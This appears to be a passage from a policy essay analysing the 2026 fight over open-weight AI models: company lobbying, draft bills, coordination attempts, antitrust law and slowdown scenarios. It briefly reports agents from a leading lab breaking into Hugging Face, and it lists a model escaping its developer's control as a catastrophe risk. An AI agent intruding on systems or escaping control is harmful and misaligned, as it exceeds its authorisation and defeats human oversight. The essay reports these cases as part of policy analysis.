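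None of these people described the restrictions the companies asked for, so it is hard to compare the private requests with the public ones. Anthropic openly wanted action against covert distillation, which its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called "IP theft and industrial espionage" on social media that same week. If its lobbyists asked officials to punish distillation and require testing, their requests matched Anthropic's public position. But Amodei's statement of 27 July was misleading if they asked officials to keep Chinese models away from American customers. The mention of the global economy is slightly awkward for him because his public argument is about security and safety.

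The possible mismatch is larger for OpenAI, which had signed a letter against premature restrictions by 25 July (Reece, 2026). According to the Times report, OpenAI's allies were quietly lobbying for restrictions while Altman publicly supported open models, but "allies" need not mean employees. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and managing their risks. OpenAI could honestly sign the letter and ask for such a framework, though it didn't explain how openness would work within one.

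Critics often cite Dean Ball as evidence of what OpenAI really thinks. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. On 17 July he wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". According to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball argues that companies will not spend billions on a new model if a free one soon matches it. He thought governments might be left as the only ones paying for frontier models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling this "full AI communism".

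Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. Other critics addressed his argument. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that using AI also counts as acceleration, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Interconnects agreed with Ball that open models reduce the leading laboratories' profits and slow their investment, but considered this good for society.

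Ball published the post under his own name, and nothing in the coverage indicates that he was speaking for OpenAI, which signed the letter about a week later. Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models. His post shows that a senior employee had thought carefully about how open weights could hurt companies like his employer, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's lobbyists said.

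OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has supported Leading the Future, a political group that planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. OpenAI, however, has asked for mandatory testing. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI says that Brockman acts in a personal capacity and that it does not direct the group. That may be true, but legislators who hear from both OpenAI and the group could reasonably wonder which to believe.

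An even weaker report about Amodei comes from the investor Gavin Baker, who said in August that people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is second-hand and has no named source, so it should count for very little.

No comparable reports have come out about what Meta and Nvidia say privately about open weights, but that may only be because reporters focused on other companies.

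### Rules that bind the companies proposing them

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic is far above these limits, so it would have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator examine its models and publish a review. If it broke the rules, it would have to pay penalties that rise with its worldwide revenue.

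The framework, published in June, does not mention open-weight models. It would probably cover Meta and Amazon. Moonshot, whose model set off the July dispute, had annualized revenue of only $300 million in June and would be exempt unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research. A rule with that exemption would do little to protect Anthropic from its strongest open competitor, although Amodei later called for testing every sufficiently capable model, which would remove the exemption.

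According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish certain information and report incidents, whatever its revenue. Larger developers would have further duties, and about five companies would fall into the top tier. A small company that trained one very large model would have obligations under this bill but none under Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic's thresholds would be a poor choice if its main aim were to burden small rivals.

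The framework could still favour closed models without naming open ones. One of its enforcement options would let an agency act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account", and a closed service has more of these safeguards than an open-weight model. That gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, but someone worried about misuse would want the same rule.

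OpenAI has also proposed rules that would bind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a check tied to government purchasing. It warns that the methods these requirements depend on do not exist yet. A company risks little by supporting a test that nobody can run yet, so the details of a proposal matter more than the general commitment. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, Axios reports.

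Meta and Nvidia mostly ask the government not to restrict open models, so they have proposed few rules that could bind themselves. We can instead check whether they follow their own principle of openness. Meta keeps its strongest models closed, and Nvidia has not opened the software that ties many programs to its chips. Neither company has broken a promise by doing this, but both promote openness most strongly for products other than the ones they most want to protect.

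### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. The report cited three unnamed people, but Anthropic confirmed the substance, and the text itself circulated that weekend. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main provisions:

- The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, meaning over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion.
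- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies they evaluate could pay them.
- Federal law would replace some state laws on AI safety.

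Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions from several critics who found the draft bill too weak. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought it would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would stop states from suspending dangerous models and make it very hard for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said the bill fell short of Anthropic's June framework, which had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as those the framework proposed.

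The comparison with June mostly supports Bores. The framework referred to a "foreseeable and material" risk, while the draft requires an imminent one. The framework listed automated AI research among the dangers that could justify action, but the draft does not allow the government to block a model on that ground alone. In June, Anthropic suggested exploring licences for evaluators and offered court approval as one option among several. The draft requires only that evaluators register, and it makes court approval compulsory.

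Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said no other frontier laboratory had done as much. He liked its provisions giving evaluators continuing work and better access to information, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He said the damage threshold came from California law and that a court could also halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. He added that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws and that the standard for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

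The draft bill is poor evidence for the kind of regulatory capture Sacks describes. A company hoping to keep rivals out with approval requirements would be unlikely to write a bill that lets a model go ahead unless a judge finds that a catastrophe is imminent. Developers of open models would presumably benefit from that strict standard as much as Anthropic would.

But mild rules can also serve the companies they regulate. One federal law is cheaper to follow than several state laws, and a weak blocking power makes Anthropic less likely to lose another launch. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Bullock suggests a less selfish motive, because someone who takes safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had reason to consider this because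 the administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced its best models offline in June.

### Which cases the tests settle

| Company | Held before it paid? | Costs it something now? | Same in private? | Binds its own products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear | Yes, somewhat | Unclear; unnamed sources report lobbying | Yes, but its October draft is weaker than its June framework |
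| OpenAI | Caution, yes; support for open release, no | Very little | Doubtful in 2022; unclear in 2026, when the sources are unnamed | Yes, though it backed the milder state bill |
| Meta | Its practice changed with its position | Yes, somewhat | Unknown | Proposes few binding rules |
| Nvidia | Cannot be tested | Almost nothing | Unknown | Proposes few binding rules |

The tests count fairly strongly against the claim that Anthropic wants to ban open models or burden small developers with paperwork. They don't establish that safety explains the rest of its policy. We would expect the draft bill from a company that worries about safety and distrusts the president, but also from a profitable company that wants little government interference.

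The 2022 messages show that competition was at least one of OpenAI's motives for publishing a model. Sutskever and Murati have since left the company, but Altman has not. It is still unclear whether the company's calls for testing reflect real concern. Mark Zuckerberg may well fear concentrated power, but Meta's record shows that this fear has not been enough to determine what the company releases. Nvidia's commercial interest fully explains its position, so its executives would have signed the letter whether or not they believed it.

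Better evidence could help distinguish safety beliefs from commercial interests. Notes from the July meetings would show whether OpenAI and Anthropic asked for anything they had publicly rejected. Bullock expects members of Congress to introduce stronger bills on independent evaluators in the coming months. If Anthropic backs one that could delay its own next model, commercial interest alone will be a much less convincing explanation for its position.

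## What the split shows about coordination between companies

Even companies that sincerely fear open weights could fail to keep dangerous ones private. If seven of eight developers keep a dangerous ability to themselves and the eighth publishes weights that contain it, anyone can download them and nobody can take them back. Most other kinds of restraint still do some good when one company refuses to take part. For example, a river gets cleaner if seven of eight factories stop dumping waste in it.

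### One release is enough

Suppose eight developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, each has a 10% chance of doing so, and they decide independently. Each then has a 90% chance of holding back, so the chance that all eight do is 0.9^8, or about 43%. That leaves about a 57% chance that at least one publishes.

If four of the eight agreed never to publish, the chance of a release would fall only to 34%. With all eight still free to choose, it would fall to 10% only if each developer's own chance were about 1.3%. Developers can also revisit a decision to hold back, but they can't reverse a release. If they faced the choice once a year with the same odds, the chance of a release within two years would be 81%.

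The 10% is invented, and real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If all eight would publish in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of a release would be 10% rather than 57%. But a developer that publishes only because a rival already has adds little to what people can download, so that kind of influence makes little difference to the danger.

The example also assumes that publishing does harm. If a model would do more good than harm, it helps that only one developer has to be willing to publish it.

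### Honest disagreement and conflicting interests

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied a version of this problem in which everybody means well. Several people can each take some action, and each will take it only if they think it would benefit the world. Their estimates of the benefit are right on average, but each contains a random error. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and harmful actions happen too often. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

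Suppose publishing a model would have a value of −1 on some scale, and the errors in developers' estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would do good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and about 75% with eight.

One of the historical examples Bostrom and colleagues give resembles the argument about open weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought secrecy was letting a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon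 to say whether the magazine was wrong.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that when several people could each take the same action alone, they should first share their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagree, each should be more reluctant to act alone, because the others' refusal is evidence that the action is a bad idea. In one of the paper's calculations, a person deciding alone should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

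This describes part of the dispute over open weights quite well. Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree about whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders, and at least one side must be overestimating something. Developers who disagree about this could learn from each other's safety tests. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the absolute frontier of cyber capability resembles the extra caution that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, since it leaves other developers to extend that frontier first.

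But their argument applies only to people who want the same thing. A developer that publishes a model to win customers gets the benefit, while strangers bear most of the harm. It could fully agree with Amodei's risk assessment and still publish. Sharing evidence won't change its decision, so somebody has to change what it gains or loses, through a law, a sanction or something offered in return.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper in which Askell and others described this second problem for AI safety in general. All developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting. The two problems look the same from outside, since in both cases the company releases its weights. Most companies probably have some of each problem, as the mixed evidence about their motives suggests.

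### Five attempts at joint action in 2026

AI companies did try to act together in 2026, and several of these attempts crossed the lines of the July dispute.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share information about covert distillation, although they compete for many of the same customers. A distiller can spread its accounts over all three services so that no company sees the whole pattern, and pooling information makes such a campaign easier to spot. The three companies lose very little by sharing, and the distillers it hurts are mostly Chinese developers, if the American accusations are right. Outsiders can't tell whether each company shares everything it knows, but none of the three companies gains much by letting a foreign rival copy the others.

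On 14 July, two days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. It would test models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight. Axios reports that its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. Because such a body could delay a launch, it would burden its members more than any of the other four attempts. It would also produce test results that somebody other than the developer could check.

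"Pacing the Frontier", a petition from more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, appeared two weeks later. It asked the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI development. Axios noted that Anthropic joined its rivals on the petition, although it had stood apart from them over the open-weights letter that same week. The petition required no sacrifice from the companies, because a government would first have to build the tools and then decide to use them. It also contained no rules for anyone to follow.

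On 12 September Amodei asked for much more, proposing that frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of an employee. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to bring in authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the proposed access.

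Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed a variation of the plan within hours. Mark Zuckerberg replied without endorsing the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

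President Trump rejected a slowdown, and by December the call had produced no joint limit on the pace of development. However, Anthropic had delayed one of its training runs, and OpenAI had agreed to what Mowshowitz calls "at least some form" of embedded evaluators.

The White House accord of 29 September brought more of the companies together. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

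1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

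The accord became more definite in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

Nvidia and Anthropic, which led opposite sides in July, could both sign the accord because none of its four layers limits what a company may publish. The first layer is hard to apply to open-weight models, since no developer can monitor a model that someone else has downloaded. Under the accord, each company decides how to handle that problem.

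| Attempt | Who took part | Cost to them | Could outsiders check compliance? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on distillation | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Very little | Hardly | Laboratories asked Congress for legal protection to cooperate |
| Standards body, 14 July | Hassabis proposed it | Possible delays to launches | Yes, through its tests | The September accord set up no such body |
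| Petition, 28 July | Over 1,100 employees, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsement | None yet | There was nothing to check | Amodei took up its name and its aim |
| Call for a slowdown, 12 September | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | None agreed jointly | Only the promise of evaluators | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; a lawsuit; rejection by Trump |
| White House accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Musk's AI business | Staff, auditors and some board time | Partly | Deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |

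### Do companies agree only when it costs them little?

A cynic could explain most of the table by saying that AI companies agree when the burden falls on someone else, as with distillation, or when the wording leaves each company free to do as it likes, as with the petition. The July letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance also fit this explanation, since neither requires a company to publish or withhold anything.

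Embedded evaluators are the best case against it. An outsider with an employee's access may find things the company would rather keep quiet, and people will notice if a company promises evaluators and never lets them in. OpenAI made this promise the same day Anthropic did, with no contract between them. Competition may have helped, because OpenAI would have looked bad refusing what its main rival had just accepted. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". Still, evaluators don't take away a company's customers or its lead, and OpenAI could decide for itself how much access to give them.

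The accord's December deadlines are also firmer than the cynic would expect, because a company either has an outside auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. But companies this size can easily afford an auditor, so we'll learn more from what happens the first time an auditor finds a serious problem just before a launch.

In early December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued another joint statement, this time with the US government, urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Several of these companies run a large part of the internet's infrastructure and will have to pay for much of the work. But they gain from it even if their rivals don't do the same, whereas the benefit of holding back a model depends on what rivals do.

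The cynical explanation doesn't predict as well who stays out. Signing the July letter would have required almost nothing of Anthropic, and endorsing the September call would have required no more of Meta than it did of Musk, but both companies declined. Joining Nvidia's alliance also required little, and four of the largest developers still stayed out. Asking little of companies seems to be necessary for a broad agreement but isn't enough, because they also care about which ideas they are seen to support.

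None of these joint efforts required a company to give up revenue or a lead over its rivals, but a company would have to do so to keep a profitable model's weights private for the common good or to delay a flagship model.

### Competition law

A more innocent explanation for the loose wording is that an exact agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. A pact to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one.

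Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it, other developers learn of the failure and pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact but still risky. If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it without considering their reasons.

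A reliable agreement to pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other members, checks, and penalties for cheating. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove in court that an agreement existed, far more than a three-word post on X does.

A company can't count on safety as a defence either. Felstead describes a case where an association of engineers banned competitive bidding and told the Supreme Court that price competition would endanger public safety. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI may be different because the danger falls mostly on people who never bought the product, but a company that makes this argument and loses has to pay three times the damage.

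Within about a week of the September call, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They will have to show that the executives reached an agreement, which is hard because the executives' replies were so brief and different.

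AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

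Other officials were more welcoming without supporting an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption, because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both men and suggests a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity as a model. Under that statement, companies can share technical information about threats with little legal risk if they leave out prices, output and plans.

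Information about fake accounts and suspicious traffic resembles the information in the 2014 statement, so the sharing on distillation is probably the legally safest of the five attempts. Mondaq warns that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law thus makes it easier for AI companies to cooperate against outsiders than to agree on limits for themselves. The cynic's explanation is hard to test as a result, because we would see the same pattern if the companies had been willing to accept real limits but their lawyers had talked them out of it.

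An agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to publish weights would probably be even harder to defend in court than an agreed slowdown. Free models hold down the price of routine AI work, and all three companies sell models, so a judge would see competitors agreeing to keep free products off the market and might mistake even a real safety motive for an excuse.

Setting standards together carries risks too. Clubic recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. The companies in the White House accord will meet regularly to discuss standards, which is legally much safer if those standards are minimums than if anyone agrees not to exceed them. Whoever helps set a safety threshold can also influence when a rival's model passes it. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral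 raises this problem about joint testing in general.

Companies have little official guidance on how far antitrust law lets them coordinate. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The next administration opened an inquiry in February 2026 but had published no replacement by that summer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reported that staff at frontier laboratories were worried about the lack of guidance and that Anthropic had asked for some. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking its contributors whether coordinated safety work needs special protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law from the 1980s and 1990s that shields joint research, would help only partly, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

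The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an exemption that would let the laboratories cooperate on safety, theft and distillation if they committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Unlike the attempts above, this would shift some of the burden of cooperation from outsiders to the companies. But it would also require companies to publish weights that they now release only when they choose to, and Anthropic, which has never published the weights of a Claude model, might prefer to do without the exemption.

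Felstead's simplest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Companies would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring, which would largely remove the antitrust problem. The federal government took a different approach in 2026.

### The August framework and the bills in Congress

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would submit advanced models for government review before release. The order is public and disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials have not published the framework, but they went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. What outsiders know about it comes from people briefed at those meetings.

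According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though it defines neither term clearly. It explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. A company that submits a closed model faces a 30-day review, during which it must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

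Officials also told the American companies that the tests would not apply to Chinese open-weight models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times. This was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models.

Excluding Chinese models changes less than it may seem to, because the framework depends on companies that want good relations with the American government, and Moonshot had already published K3's weights. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials were still discussing separate restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

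Leaving out American open models was more of a choice. An American developer could easily hand over its weights for testing a month before publishing them, and a test can't make a difference once the weights are public. The August definition would exclude a strong open model from Meta or Amazon but cover a closed model of the same strength. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

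The exclusion removes one obstacle for companies that are trying to catch up, and it may also help Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

Secrecy favours the largest companies. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that rules known only to the biggest developers disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories and could lead to regulatory capture. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes regulation.

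The bill in Congress that deals most directly with open models is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. It would promote the adoption of American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which calls this a double standard. The bill's last reported advance was on 1 September, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) also covered.

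Even if it became law, the bill as described would not stop anyone from publishing or using a model. It is meant to make more of the releases American, and it would leave the one-release problem unchanged.

In June, members of both parties published a draft of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, for comment. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says the draft would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years. Large frontier developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and states could no longer regulate how companies develop frontier models. CAISI's guidelines would be voluntary, so this draft wouldn't require companies to hold back weights either.

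### A slowdown without the open-weight developers

If the closed developers found a legal way to slow down together, the benefit would depend on what the open-weight developers did. Suppose the best closed model is three months ahead of the best open one, and both sides normally make a month of progress each month. The closed developers then agree to work at half speed, while the open developers keep their usual pace.

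The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after six months. After a year, the best open model has made twelve months of progress. Without the slowdown, the best closed model would have been fifteen months past the open developers' starting point. So a year of restraint delays the most capable model in the world by only three months, the size of the original lead. From the sixth month on, anyone can also download the most capable model.

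This is too pessimistic if followers depend on leaders. Open-weight developers learn from closed models, through distillation and by seeing what is possible, so they might slow down too. If they fell to three-quarters of their normal speed, the lead would last a year, and the most capable model at the end of that year would be six months less advanced than otherwise. In cybersecurity, where estimates of the gap range from four to seven months, the closed developers would have longer before anyone caught up.

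A slowdown could still help with Amodei's main worry even if no open-weight developer joined. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and the companies with the strongest models are the ones most likely to lose control of something dangerous in the near future. If they used the extra months to make their agents safer, everyone would benefit. A slowdown without open-weight developers would do less to prevent misuse, because criminals can use any model that is good enough for their purpose.

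Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement that covers them needs China. Amodei's third step is for democratic governments to seek such an agreement "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Until there is an agreement, he wants to preserve their lead with the chip and distillation measures he proposed in July and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

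The Chinese response was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China had reason to object, since it would be agreeing to slow down while in second place, at the request of people who also want to cut off its chips. The United States could offer to relax the chip controls in return, but Amodei regards them as the most direct protection against what he fears most.

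*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government make safer open-weight models a national priority, which doesn't require anyone else's consent. Developers who want a free model might then choose one with better safeguards, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was most useful.

An agreement that only limited the release of weights might be easier to reach than one about the pace of research. A country can hide a training run, but it can't publish a model in secret, so the other side would know about a violation at once. China might also accept a limit that left its developers free to build and sell whatever they liked. Moonshot's rule against extending the frontier of cyber capability is already close to such a limit. But the other side would find out only after the weights were public, so a penalty could discourage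 the next release but couldn't undo the one that had just happened.
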